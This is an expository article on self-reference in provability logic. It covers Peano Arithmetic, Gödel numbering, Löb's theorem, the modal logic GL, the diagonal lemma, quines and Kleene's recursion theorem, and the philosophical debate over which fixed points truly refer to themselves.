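# Self-Reference in Provability Logic: The Diagonal Lemma, Modal Fixed Points and Agents Defined by Quining

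## What does it mean for a theory to talk about its own proofs?

Provability logic is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what formal theories of arithmetic can prove about their own proofs. It grew out of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and a theorem that Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Both proofs use sentences that refer to themselves, such as a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is unprovable. In 1975, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that a large class of these sentences have equivalents without self-reference (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applied that theorem to programs that can read each other's source code before they choose whether to cooperate.

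All of this work uses a theory of arithmetic, a way to encode its sentences as numbers, a formula that expresses provability, and a modal logic that describes how that formula behaves.

### Peano Arithmetic

A formal theory has a fixed language, a set of axioms and a set of rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds the requirement that a mechanical procedure be able to recognise the axioms and the correct applications of the rules. A computer can therefore check any alleged proof, although it may be unable to determine whether a given sentence has one.

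Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has the constant 0, a mark ′ for "the next number after", the signs +, × and =, and the usual logical symbols. The number 3 has the name 0′′′. Two of the axioms are that 0 comes after no number and that different numbers have different successors. Four more fix addition and multiplication by recursion:

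- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′
- x × 0 = 0
- x × y′ = (x × y) + x

The remaining axioms are the instances of induction. For every formula φ(x), PA has an axiom saying that if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can easily check whether a sentence is one of them. "PA proves S", written PA ⊢ S, means that there is a proof of S from the axioms of PA.

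Provability in this sense differs from truth. An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds of the actual natural numbers. Every sentence that PA proves is true, because PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. But some true sentences have no proof in PA. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory that has mechanically recognisable axioms and contains a modest amount of arithmetic has an undecided sentence, which it neither proves nor disproves. PA is such a theory, and either its undecided sentence or that sentence's negation must be true. Adding this unprovable truth to PA as an axiom gives a theory that proves it in one line, but the new theory has undecided sentences of its own.

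### Sentences and proofs as numbers

PA's variables range over numbers and nothing else. To express a fact about sentences in PA, one first has to encode the sentences as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives a scheme based on prime factorisation, the device that Gödel himself used. Each symbol gets a code: 1 for 0, 2 for ′, 3 for +, 4 for ×, 5 for =, and so on. A string of symbols then becomes a product of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, … in order, with the symbol codes as exponents. The sentence 0 = 0 has the codes 1, 5, 1, so its number is

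2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Decoding works by factoring. The number 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 stand for the symbols 0 and ′, so the string is 0′, which is PA's name for the number one. The codes grow fast (0′ = 0′ already has the number 47,643,750), but their size doesn't matter, because all we need is a mechanical routine that converts each string to its number and back.

The number of a sentence S is called its Gödel number and is written ⌜S⌝. Church (2019) compares the corner marks to quotation marks in his lecture notes, *Provability Logic*. Inside a formula, ⌜S⌝ stands for PA's name for that number, so a formula applied to ⌜S⌝ mentions S without asserting it.

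A proof is a finite list of formulas, so a single number can encode a whole proof too. Because proof-checking is mechanical, PA's language contains a formula Prf(x, y) that is true exactly when x encodes a proof in PA of the formula with number y. PA settles every particular case of it: for any two given numbers, PA proves either that the first encodes a proof of the second or that it does not. The provability predicate puts a quantifier in front:

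Prov(y) := ∃x Prf(x, y).

Read literally, Prov(⌜S⌝) means that some number stands in a complicated arithmetical relation to ⌜S⌝. It is true exactly when PA proves S. PA can "talk about" its own proofs only in this sense.

Prov(⌜S⌝) means that some number encodes a proof of S. If S has a proof, PA can prove Prov(⌜S⌝) from the number that encodes that proof. If S has no proof, PA can still prove, for each number, that it doesn't encode a proof of S, but these infinitely many results need not combine into one finite proof that no number does.

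### The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem

Almost everything that follows uses only three facts about Prov. Löb isolated them as a simpler replacement for the conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used in 1939. For all sentences A and B:

1. If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝). Whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. The name for this condition is necessitation.
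2. PA ⊢ Prov(⌜A → B⌝) → (Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜B⌝)). PA proves that its theorems are closed under modus ponens, the step from A and A → B to B. In other words, provability distributes over implication.
3. PA ⊢ Prov(⌜A⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜A⌝)⌝). PA proves that provable sentences are provably provable.

Condition 1 is a fact about PA stated from outside the theory, and condition 3 is the same fact formalized as a theorem of PA. Condition 1 is easy to show, because if a proof of A has number p, PA proves that p encodes a proof of A, and therefore that some number does. Conditions 2 and 3 require detailed work on how the formula Prf is built, which Church calls "quite delicate and technical". Saitou and Noguchi (2026) have now had that work checked by computer. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* constructs the predicate in the proof language Lean and derives all three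 conditions, even for a theory with much less induction than PA.

Missing from the list is the principle Prov(⌜S⌝) → S, that if PA proves S then S holds. Every instance of it is true, because PA proves only truths. One might expect PA to prove at least the harmless-looking instances. Löb's theorem rules this out except where the instance is trivial:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ Prov(⌜S⌝) → S, then PA ⊢ S.

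The proof needs a self-referential sentence and comes later, but one application takes a single line. Let ⊥ be a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 0′. PA is inconsistent exactly when it proves ⊥, so ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝) expresses that PA is consistent. This sentence is logically the same as Prov(⌜⊥⌝) → ⊥, and Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of S gives

PA ⊢ ¬Prov(⌜⊥⌝) ⟹ PA ⊢ ⊥.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. It follows that PA does not prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA. PA can verify that an inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in PA that even one sentence is unprovable would give a proof in PA that PA is consistent.

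A theory stronger than PA can prove that PA is consistent. Barasz and colleagues use a sequence of theories in which PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. PA+1 therefore proves that PA is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency.

### The logic GL

In provability logic, □A stands for "A is provable", because nested corner marks soon become unreadable and the three conditions resemble the laws of modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". Its formulas are built from sentence letters p, q, …, the constants ⊤ (always true) and ⊥ (always false), the ordinary connectives, and □. The dual operator is ◇, where ◇A abbreviates ¬□¬A and means that A is consistent with the theory. The formula □⊥ means that the theory is inconsistent.

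Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, has these axioms:

- all propositional tautologies
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A

The rules of GL are modus ponens and necessitation. By necessitation, if A is a theorem, then so is □A. The rule does not let us infer □A from an assumption A, and GL does not prove A → □A in general.

The last axiom is Löb's theorem in the form of an implication, and PA proves every arithmetical instance of it. Condition 3 needs no separate axiom because it follows from the others. Let ⊡A stand for A ∧ □A. Since □⊡A implies □A, GL proves A → (□⊡A → ⊡A). Necessitation and distribution turn this into □A → □(□⊡A → ⊡A). Löb's axiom, applied to ⊡A, then yields □A → □⊡A. Since □⊡A implies □□A, GL proves □A → □□A. Saitou and Noguchi consider this derivation a tedious puzzle and add □A → □□A as a further axiom in their Lean version.

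We translate a modal formula into arithmetic by choosing an arithmetical sentence for each sentence letter, and this choice is called a realization. The connectives stay as they are, ⊥ becomes a false arithmetical sentence, and □A becomes Prov applied to the Gödel number of the translation of A. If p stands for "there are infinitely many primes", then □p → □□p becomes the sentence that if PA proves there are infinitely many primes, then PA proves that it proves this. A letterless sentence, which contains no sentence letters, has only one translation.

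Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL fits PA exactly:

GL ⊢ A if and only if PA proves the translation of A under every realization.

The left-to-right direction is soundness, which is proved by checking that PA obeys each axiom and rule of GL. The other direction is much harder. For each formula that GL does not prove, Solovay constructed a realization that turns it into an arithmetical sentence PA does not prove. GL therefore proves every general law of provability that PA can prove and that propositional modal language can express. This is a large practical gain because an algorithm can decide which modal formulas GL proves, while no algorithm can decide which arithmetical sentences PA proves.

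GL proves exactly the formulas that PA proves under every realization, but a larger set of formulas is true under every realization. For example, □p → p is always true, yet GL does not prove it. Solovay also proved that the always-true formulas are those that follow by modus ponens from the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A. This larger system cannot include necessitation, which would turn □⊥ → ⊥ into □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom would then yield □⊥, which together with □⊥ → ⊥ yields a contradiction.

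### Kripke models and ranks

To find out whether GL proves a formula, it is usually easier to draw a diagram than to look for a derivation. A finite Kripke model of GL is a finite, non-empty set of points, or worlds, with a relation between them. If the relation holds from w to v, then w "sees" v. The relation is transitive (if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u) and has no cycles, so no world sees itself. Each world assigns true or false to each sentence letter, and the connectives work as usual within a world. The rule for the box is:

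□A is true at w if and only if A is true at every world that w sees.

At a world that sees nothing, □A is true for every A, because the world sees none at which A could fail. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model. GL therefore does not prove □p → p, which is false at a world that sees nothing and where p is false. It also does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, which is false at a world that sees two others, one where p is true and one where p is false. By Solovay's theorem, it follows that for some sentence S, PA does not prove "S is provable or ¬S is provable", and such an S must be undecided in PA.

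The rank of a world is the length of the longest chain of steps that starts from it. A world of rank 0 sees no worlds. A world of rank n sees at least one world of each lower rank and none of rank n or higher. We can use ranks to show why Löb's axiom holds in these models. Suppose □A is false at w. Then w sees some world at which A is false; let v be one of lowest rank. By transitivity, w also sees every world that v sees. Those worlds have lower rank than v, so A is true at all of them. Hence □A is true at v while A is false, so □A → A is false at v. Since w sees v, □(□A → A) is false at w, as the axiom requires.

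The rank of a world also determines which formulas built from □ and ⊥ alone are true there. Since ⊥ is true nowhere, □⊥ is true at w exactly when w sees no world, that is, when w has rank 0. So □□⊥ is true at w exactly when every world that w sees has rank 0, which means that w has rank 0 or 1. In general, □ⁿ⊥, with n boxes, is true exactly at the worlds of rank less than n.

| Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 or higher |
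|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false |
| □□⊥ → □⊥ | true | false | true |

The first and fourth rows agree, so GL proves □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥, which means that the theory proves its own consistency exactly when it is inconsistent. This is the second incompleteness theorem as a theorem of GL.

Whether a letterless sentence is true at a world depends only on the world's rank. *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations* (2020) uses this well-known fact to reduce provability for these sentences to truth along a single infinite chain of ranks. PA proves a letterless sentence exactly when it is true at every rank. For n ≥ 1, the added axioms of PA+n amount to ¬□ⁿ⊥, which rules out the ranks below n, so PA+n proves the sentences that are true at every rank from n upwards. A letterless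 sentence is true of the natural numbers if it is true at all sufficiently high ranks. For example, the sentence in the last row of the table, □□⊥ → □⊥, fails only at rank 1, so it is true of the natural numbers and PA+2 proves it, but PA and PA+1 do not.

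## How can a sentence refer to itself?

An English sentence can refer to itself with the word "this", as in "This sentence has five words". The language of PA has no such word. A sentence can be named in it by its Gödel number, but that number isn't fixed until all of the sentence's symbols are in place, so writing a sentence that names itself seems to require already having the finished sentence. A sentence can avoid this problem by describing the steps that construct a sentence, with the steps chosen so that they construct the sentence that contains the description.

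### Quine's sentence and self-printing programs

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave an example in English:

"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

The subject of this sentence is a phrase in quotation marks. The predicate describes the operation of writing a phrase's quotation in front of the phrase. If we apply this operation to the quoted phrase, we get the whole sentence back. The sentence is therefore true exactly when it is false, although it contains neither "this" nor a name for itself.

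In the Open Logic Project's *The Fixed-Point Lemma*, diagonalizing a phrase means writing it after its own quotation. Diagonalizing "yields falsehood" gives "'Yields falsehood' yields falsehood", which is about the two-word phrase, not about itself. To get a sentence that refers to itself, we have to diagonalize a phrase that mentions diagonalization.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference* replaces falsehood with an arbitrary property P and obtains a sentence that is true if and only if it has P. For example, if P is the property of having fewer than thirty words, the sentence is: "Yields fewer than thirty words when preceded by its quotation" yields fewer than thirty words when preceded by its quotation. It has twenty words, so it is true.

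The same trick works in programming. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without taking any input or reading the file in which it is stored. Douglas Hofstadter named these programs after Quine in 1979. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template, the text of the whole program with a gap marked `%r`. (In a template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) In the second line, `s % s` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, and the program prints the result. So the program uses the string `s` twice, once as instructions for building a text and once as material to copy into that text.

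A program that can build its own source code can also do other things with it. This one prints 50, which is the number of characters in its two lines, including the line break between them:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

### The diagonal lemma

In arithmetic, Gödel numbers take the place of quotations. Substitution takes the place of "preceded by", because a formula has a free variable where an English predicate has room for a subject. The diagonalization of a formula α(x) is the sentence α(⌜α⌝), which we get by replacing x with PA's name for the Gödel number of α(x).

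**Diagonal lemma.** For every formula φ(x) with no free variable other than x, there is a sentence S such that PA ⊢ S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝).

Logicians call S a fixed point of φ. The proof constructs it in four steps.

1. Let diag be the function that takes the Gödel number of a formula α(x) to the Gödel number of its diagonalization α(⌜α⌝). For numbers that do not encode such a formula, let its value be 0. A computer can calculate diag by decoding the number, making the substitution and encoding the result.
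2. PA's language has no symbol for diag, but it has a formula Diag(x, y) that represents the function. This means that whenever diag(n) = m, PA proves Diag(n, m) and also proves that m is the only number y for which Diag(n, y) holds. Every computable function has a formula that represents it in this way.
3. Let α(x) := ∃y(Diag(x, y) ∧ φ(y)). In words, the diagonalization of the formula with number x has the property φ.
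4. Let S := α(⌜α⌝). Written out, S is ∃y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) ∧ φ(y)).

By its definition, S is the diagonalization of α(x), so diag(⌜α⌝) = ⌜S⌝. Since Diag represents diag, PA proves two facts:

(a) Diag(⌜α⌝, ⌜S⌝)

(b) ∀y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) → y = ⌜S⌝)

We can now check both directions of the equivalence, using only steps that PA can carry out.

*From S to φ(⌜S⌝).* Suppose S. Then there is a number y such that Diag(⌜α⌝, y) and φ(y). By (b), y is ⌜S⌝, so φ(⌜S⌝).

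*From φ(⌜S⌝) to S.* Suppose φ(⌜S⌝). Together with (a), this gives Diag(⌜α⌝, ⌜S⌝) ∧ φ(⌜S⌝). So some number y satisfies Diag(⌜α⌝, y) ∧ φ(y), and that is what S states. ∎

The proof uses no induction, so it also works in Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory that replaces PA's induction axioms with the axiom that every number other than 0 has a predecessor. The proof assumes nothing about φ, and it doesn't show whether S is true.

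The best-known application takes ¬Prov(x) as φ(x). The lemma then gives a sentence G, the Gödel sentence, such that PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If PA proved G, it would prove Prov(⌜G⌝) by necessitation and ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) by the equivalence, and PA would be inconsistent. So PA does not prove G. G is therefore true, and since PA proves only truths, it does not prove ¬G either.

Gödel constructed this sentence in 1931. Gaifman (2004), in a talk for the *Logic and Computation Seminar* at the University of Pennsylvania, traced the idea to Georg Cantor's diagonal argument of 1891 and credited Rudolf Carnap with first stating the general lemma, in 1934. Smith (2012), in *The Diagonalization Lemma (historical qn)*, disputed the usual credit to Carnap, arguing that he showed that the equivalence S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝) is true, but not that the theory proves it. Provability logic needs the stronger result, because necessitation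 applies only to what PA proves. Proof assistants have since checked the lemma in formal proofs of the incompleteness theorems, including Saitou and Noguchi's in Lean.

### Why there is no infinite regress

Under the prime-factorisation coding, a sentence cannot refer to itself by containing its own quotation, which would seem to need a quotation of itself inside it, and so on forever. The quotation of a sentence is PA's name for its Gödel number, and PA's name for a number n has n + 1 symbols. A sentence with L symbols has a Gödel number greater than L, because that number is at least the product of the first L primes. The quotation is therefore longer than the sentence and cannot fit inside it.

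S contains the name of ⌜α⌝, which is a smaller number than ⌜S⌝, and the formula Diag, which describes how to calculate ⌜S⌝ from ⌜α⌝. S therefore contains a way to calculate its quotation rather than the quotation itself. The construction is not circular, because φ determines α, α determines its Gödel number, and the two together determine S. Likewise, the string in the first Python program is only part of the program, and Python builds the full text from it when the program runs.

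This argument depends on the coding. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) describes a more direct method that Saul Kripke published and credited to Raymond Smullyan. The method uses only odd numbers as ordinary codes, then gives a chosen formula a special code outside the ordinary scheme. Albert Visser devised a coding that builds in self-reference for every formula φ(x) by ensuring that some number n is the code of the sentence φ(n). *Self-reference Upfront* (2020), by Balthasar Grabmayr and Visser, studies codings of this kind. They make the diagonal lemma trivial, but provability logic does not require them.

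### Kleene's recursion theorem

Stephen Kleene proved the corresponding theorem about programs in 1938. We number all programs and write {e}(x) for the output of program e on input x.

**Recursion theorem.** For every computable function F(n, x), there is a program e such that {e}(x) = F(e, x) for every x.

F describes what to do with a program's code n and an input x. According to the theorem, some program e does this with its own code. F may be undefined for some inputs, and e runs forever on those.

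To prove the theorem, let d(n) be the program that, on input x, runs program n on the pair (n, x). We can calculate d(n) from n by a simple edit, which fixes the first input of program n as the number n. Now let a be a program that takes a pair (n, x), calculates d(n), and then calculates F(d(n), x). Finally, let e := d(a). Then

{e}(x) = {a}(a, x) = F(d(a), x) = F(e, x). ∎

The steps match those of the diagonal lemma and the Python quine:

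| | Python quine | Diagonal lemma | Recursion theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with a gap | the string `s` | the formula α(x) | the program a |
| Applying a template to itself | `s % s` | diag | d |
| What to do with the result | print it | state that φ holds of it | calculate F from it |
| Finished object | the two-line program | S = α(⌜α⌝) | e = d(a) |
| Outcome | the output is the source code | S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝) | {e}(x) = F(e, x) |

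The Open Logic Project considers the diagonal lemma and the recursion theorem to be the same idea, used to define a statement in terms of itself in the first case and a function in the second. They differ in what happens when the definition seems contradictory. Suppose F(n, x) is the result of running program n on x and adding 1. The recursion theorem provides a program e that computes F(e, x), so {e}(x) = {e}(x) + 1. No number satisfies this equation, so e never halts. A sentence of arithmetic has no equivalent of not halting, because it is either true or false.

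The recursion theorem lets us write "let this program search for a proof that it will output 1" and be sure that such a program exists. Barasz and colleagues use this kind of construction to define programs that reason about each other.

### Sentences that refer to one another

A program that reasons about an opponent, which in turn reasons about that program, calls for two sentences that refer to each other. The lemma extends to this case. For any formulas φ₁(x, y) and φ₂(x, y), there are sentences S₁ and S₂ such that PA proves

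- S₁ ↔ φ₁(⌜S₁⌝, ⌜S₂⌝)
- S₂ ↔ φ₂(⌜S₁⌝, ⌜S₂⌝)

The proof replaces diag with a more general substitution function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* already proves the ordinary lemma with a function subst(n, m), which puts the name of m into the formula with number n, so that diag(n) is subst(n, n). For two sentences, let sub(n, j, k) be the number of the sentence that results from putting the names of j and k for x and y in the formula with number n, and let Sub(n, j, k, u) represent it. For i = 1 and i = 2, define

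αᵢ(x, y) := ∃u∃v(Sub(x, x, y, u) ∧ Sub(y, x, y, v) ∧ φᵢ(u, v))

and let Sᵢ := αᵢ(⌜α₁⌝, ⌜α₂⌝). In both sentences, the first Sub clause picks out ⌜S₁⌝ as the value of u and the second picks out ⌜S₂⌝ as the value of v. The rest of the proof is the same as before, and the method works for any finite number of sentences.

Picollo (2018), in *Reference in Arithmetic*, gives a pair that behaves like a Gödel sentence split in two:

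- A ↔ Prov(⌜B⌝)
- B ↔ ¬Prov(⌜A⌝)

PA decides neither A nor B. Suppose PA proved A. Then A would be true, so PA would prove B and hence ¬Prov(⌜A⌝). But by necessitation PA would also prove Prov(⌜A⌝), a contradiction. So PA does not prove A, and B is true. If PA proved B, it would prove Prov(⌜B⌝) and therefore A, which we have just ruled out. So PA does not prove B, and A is false. PA cannot prove ¬B, because ¬B is false. Nor can it prove ¬A, because ¬A is equivalent to the statement that B is unprovable, and by the second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable.

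The lemma also holds for formulas with extra variables. For every formula φ(x, z) there is a formula S(z) such that PA proves S(z) ↔ φ(⌜S⌝, z) for all z. The extra variables play no active part in the proof (MIT OpenCourseWare).

### Is a fixed point about itself?

The diagonal lemma proves only that a fixed point S of φ is provably equivalent to φ(⌜S⌝). Textbooks often describe S as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property φ, but provable equivalence doesn't establish this, since any two theorems of PA are provably equivalent whatever they are about.

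A sentence can be a fixed point of a formula without referring to itself. For example, PA proves 0 = 0, so by necessitation PA also proves Prov(⌜0 = 0⌝). Hence PA ⊢ 0 = 0 ↔ Prov(⌜0 = 0⌝), and 0 = 0 is a fixed point of "x is provable". But 0 = 0 mentions only the number zero, not its own Gödel number or any notion of proof.

Picollo calls the idea that a sentence S refers to itself whenever it is a fixed point of some formula the "naive view". Hannes Leitgeb had pointed out that this makes every sentence self-referential. For any sentence S, let φ(x) be the formula x = x ∧ S. Then φ(⌜S⌝) is ⌜S⌝ = ⌜S⌝ ∧ S, which is logically equivalent to S. Being a fixed point of one particular formula, such as Prov(x), is a stronger condition that many sentences do not meet.

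#### Henkin's question and Kreisel's answer

The issue first came up in a problem Leon Henkin posed in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952. Henkin considered a formula with Gödel number q that expresses that the formula with number q is provable, and asked whether it is provable or independent. The answer isn't obvious because neither possibility leads to a contradiction. If the sentence is provable, it is true, and if it is unprovable, it is false.

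Halbach and Visser (2014) point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that Henkin did not ask about every fixed point of the provability predicate, since 0 = 0 is one and is clearly not what he had in mind. They suggest that he left out the possibility that his sentence is refutable because refuting it would amount to proving that something is unprovable, contrary to the second incompleteness theorem.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. By his criterion, a formula P(x) expresses provability in PA if, for every sentence A, PA proves P(⌜A⌝) exactly when it proves A. He gave two such formulas, one with a provable Henkin sentence and one with a refutable one. Henkin, who refereed the paper, suggested simpler examples.

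These examples use a stronger form of the diagonal lemma. Suppose we add function symbols to PA's language, including one for diag, along with axioms that define them. For any φ(x), let t be the term diag(⌜φ(diag(x))⌝). The diagonalization of φ(diag(x)) is φ(t), so PA proves t = ⌜φ(t)⌝. The sentence φ(t) therefore contains a term, t, that names φ(t) itself.

To get the refutable example, choose a term t such that PA proves

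t = ⌜t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t)⌝

and define P(x) := x ≠ t ∧ Prov(x). Then P(t) is the sentence t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t), which is the sentence that t names. So P(t) applies the predicate P to its own name, and PA refutes it because t ≠ t is contradictory.

P nevertheless meets Kreisel's criterion. If A is any sentence other than P(t), PA proves ⌜A⌝ ≠ t, so P(⌜A⌝) is equivalent to Prov(⌜A⌝). If A is P(t), PA proves neither A nor P(⌜A⌝), so the criterion holds in this case too. The provable example instead uses the formula x = t ∨ Prov(x), where the term t now names the sentence t = t ∨ Prov(t).

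In a 1954 review, Henkin rejected these formulas as ways to express provability. The second, for instance, expresses that x is provable or equal to a certain number. It holds of the same sentences as "x is provable", but Henkin considered it a different proposition. He wanted an answer for the standard predicate Prov(x). Löb gave one in 1955 by showing that every fixed point of a predicate that satisfies the three derivability conditions is provable. The predicate in Kreisel's refutable example therefore violates at least one of these conditions.

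Henkin's objection concerns the predicate, but Craig Smoryński noticed decades later that the choice of the term t also matters. Applying the standard diagonal construction to the same formula P(x) gives a different term s, and PA proves s ≠ t. P agrees with Prov at s, so P(s) is provably equivalent to Prov(⌜P(s)⌝), and by Löb's theorem PA proves P(s). So P(s) is provable and P(t) is refutable, although each sentence applies the same predicate to its own name.

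Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* (2014), conclude that the properties of such sentences can depend on three choices: the coding, the formula that expresses the property, and the method for obtaining the fixed point. The coding matters, for example, when the property is "x is even". If we code sentences using powers of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on, every sentence has an even number, so a sentence that ascribes evenness to itself is provable. If we start at 3 instead, every sentence has an odd number, and such a sentence is refutable.

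The standard diagonal construction does not settle the matter either. In *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, Halbach (2021) reports that Visser found a predicate that meets Kreisel's criterion and has a refutable standard fixed point. Picollo found another whose standard fixed point is neither provable nor refutable.

#### What self-reference might require

Halbach and Visser attribute a stricter requirement to Henkin and Kreisel, who seem to have taken it for granted. On the Kreisel–Henkin criterion, a sentence says of itself that it has the property φ if it has the form φ(t), where t is a term without variables whose value is ⌜φ(t)⌝. This excludes 0 = 0, which contains no name for itself. It also excludes the sentence S from the proof of the diagonal lemma, ∃y(Diag(⌜α⌝, y) ∧ φ(y)), which describes ⌜S⌝ but contains no term for it. Richard Heck accepted this consequence and considered reference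 by a term the only true kind. Leitgeb thought that any account on which the usual Gödel sentence is not self-referential leaves out the standard example.

Picollo avoids this result by allowing a sentence to refer to an object either by mentioning it with a term or by quantifying over it. "Some prime number is even" refers to the prime numbers, and in the same way a sentence of the form ∃y(A(y) ∧ B(y)) refers to everything that satisfies A. The only number that satisfies Diag(⌜α⌝, y) is ⌜S⌝, so S refers to itself. On this account, S is self-referential because of its form, not because it is equivalent to φ(⌜S⌝).

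On Picollo's account, logically equivalent sentences can refer to different things. Leitgeb proposed that they should always refer to the same things, which is appealing if reference is a matter of meaning. But under this condition every sentence would refer to every other, because any sentence A is logically equivalent to A ∧ ⌜B⌝ = ⌜B⌝, which mentions B. Picollo therefore keeps only a restricted version of the condition, for equivalences that rearrange a sentence without adding new parts.

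Picollo's account still has some odd results. PA's name for the number 3 is 0′′′, which contains the names of 2, 1 and 0. A sentence that names one Gödel number therefore also refers to every sentence with a smaller Gödel number. Picollo argues that trying to exclude these references creates worse problems. In some infinite chains, each sentence mentions only the next one, but Picollo's definitions still classify these sentences as self-referential.

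Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, keep the Kreisel–Henkin criterion but consider it too permissive. Kreisel's refutable sentence P(t) satisfies it only because t already occurs in the formula P(x). They call such a fixed point accidental. The same sentence can also ascribe several properties to itself. Since t occurs three times in t ≠ t ∧ Prov(t), replacing one, two or all three occurrences with x gives seven formulas, and the sentence counts as ascribing to itself the property each one expresses.

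To exclude accidental fixed points, Grabmayr and colleagues require the term t to come from a uniform method, one that treats every formula alike and uses only basic operations such as substitution and naming. Gödel's construction is uniform. They also require that the naming of expressions have no circles or infinite descending chains, since a contrived coding could otherwise reintroduce accidental fixed points. Together, the two conditions rule out Kreisel's example, but Grabmayr and colleagues do not consider them definitive. They also leave open whether reference by quantification is genuine self-reference.

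#### Why provability logic can ignore the dispute

The disagreement over which sentences, if any, are really about themselves doesn't affect what PA proves about the fixed points of the standard provability predicate. Proofs about these fixed points use only the equivalence S ↔ φ(⌜S⌝) and the derivability conditions, not the internal structure of S. All the fixed points of ¬Prov(x) are provably equivalent to the consistency of PA, and all the fixed points of Prov(x) are provable. More generally, by the modal fixed-point theorem, any two fixed points are provably equivalent if every self-mention lies under □.

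Two sentences can be provably equivalent and still differ in other respects. Grabmayr and colleagues therefore object to the phrase "the Gödel sentence", because the same reasoning would let us speak of "the theorem" of PA, since all its theorems are provably equivalent. The choice of fixed point also matters for predicates whose fixed points are not all provably equivalent. For sentences of limited complexity, PA can define truth with a formula T(x), proving T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for each such sentence A. Both 0 = 0 and 0 = 0′ are then fixed points of T(x), but PA proves the first and refutes the second. We therefore have to decide which fixed points count as stating their own truth before we can ask whether a sentence that does so is provable.

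## Why must the self-reference lie under a provability operator?

A modal formula A(p) is modalized in p if every p in it lies inside some □. For example, ¬□p, □p → q and □(q → ¬p) are modalized in p, but p ∨ ¬□p is not, because its first p is outside the box. The modal fixed-point theorem covers the equations p ↔ A(p) in which A(p) is modalized in p. This condition is needed because the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to its own quotation but not to its own truth.

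### From quotations to boxes

The diagonal lemma applies to any formula φ(x) about numbers, and □ translates into such a formula, Prov(x). Applying the lemma to ¬Prov(x) gives the Gödel sentence, which solves p ↔ ¬□p in arithmetic.

If the box contains more than p alone, φ has to include a calculation. For the equation p ↔ □(q → ¬p), let Q be the arithmetical sentence we choose for q. We need a sentence S equivalent to Prov(⌜Q → ¬S⌝). A computer can calculate ⌜Q → ¬S⌝ from ⌜S⌝ by decoding S, writing "Q → ¬" in front of it and encoding the result. PA has a formula that represents this function, so φ(x) can express that the sentence with the calculated number is provable. Nested boxes work the same way, since ⌜¬Prov(⌜S⌝)⌝ is also computable from ⌜S⌝. For every formula A(p) that is modalized in p, the lemma therefore gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to the translation of A(p) with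 S in place of p.

This method fails for p ∨ ¬□p. We would need a formula φ(x) such that φ(⌜S⌝) is equivalent to S ∨ ¬Prov(⌜S⌝), whichever sentence S the lemma produces. To express the S outside Prov, φ would have to contain a predicate T(x) such that PA proves T(⌜S⌝) ↔ S. The English predicate "is true" works this way, since "'Snow is white' is true" amounts to "Snow is white", but PA has no such predicate.

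### Tarski's theorem

**Tarski's theorem.** If PA is consistent, there is no formula T(x) such that PA ⊢ T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A.

*Proof.* Suppose there is such a formula. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬T(x), gives a sentence λ such that PA ⊢ λ ↔ ¬T(⌜λ⌝). By the assumption about T, PA ⊢ T(⌜λ⌝) ↔ λ. Together these give PA ⊢ λ ↔ ¬λ, so PA is inconsistent. ∎

λ is the arithmetical version of the liar, "This sentence is false". *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi, 2020) also gives a semantic version of the theorem: no arithmetical formula is true of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true sentences. The proof uses the same λ and the fact that PA's theorems are true. PA's language therefore cannot express that a sentence is true, although it can express that a sentence is provable in PA.

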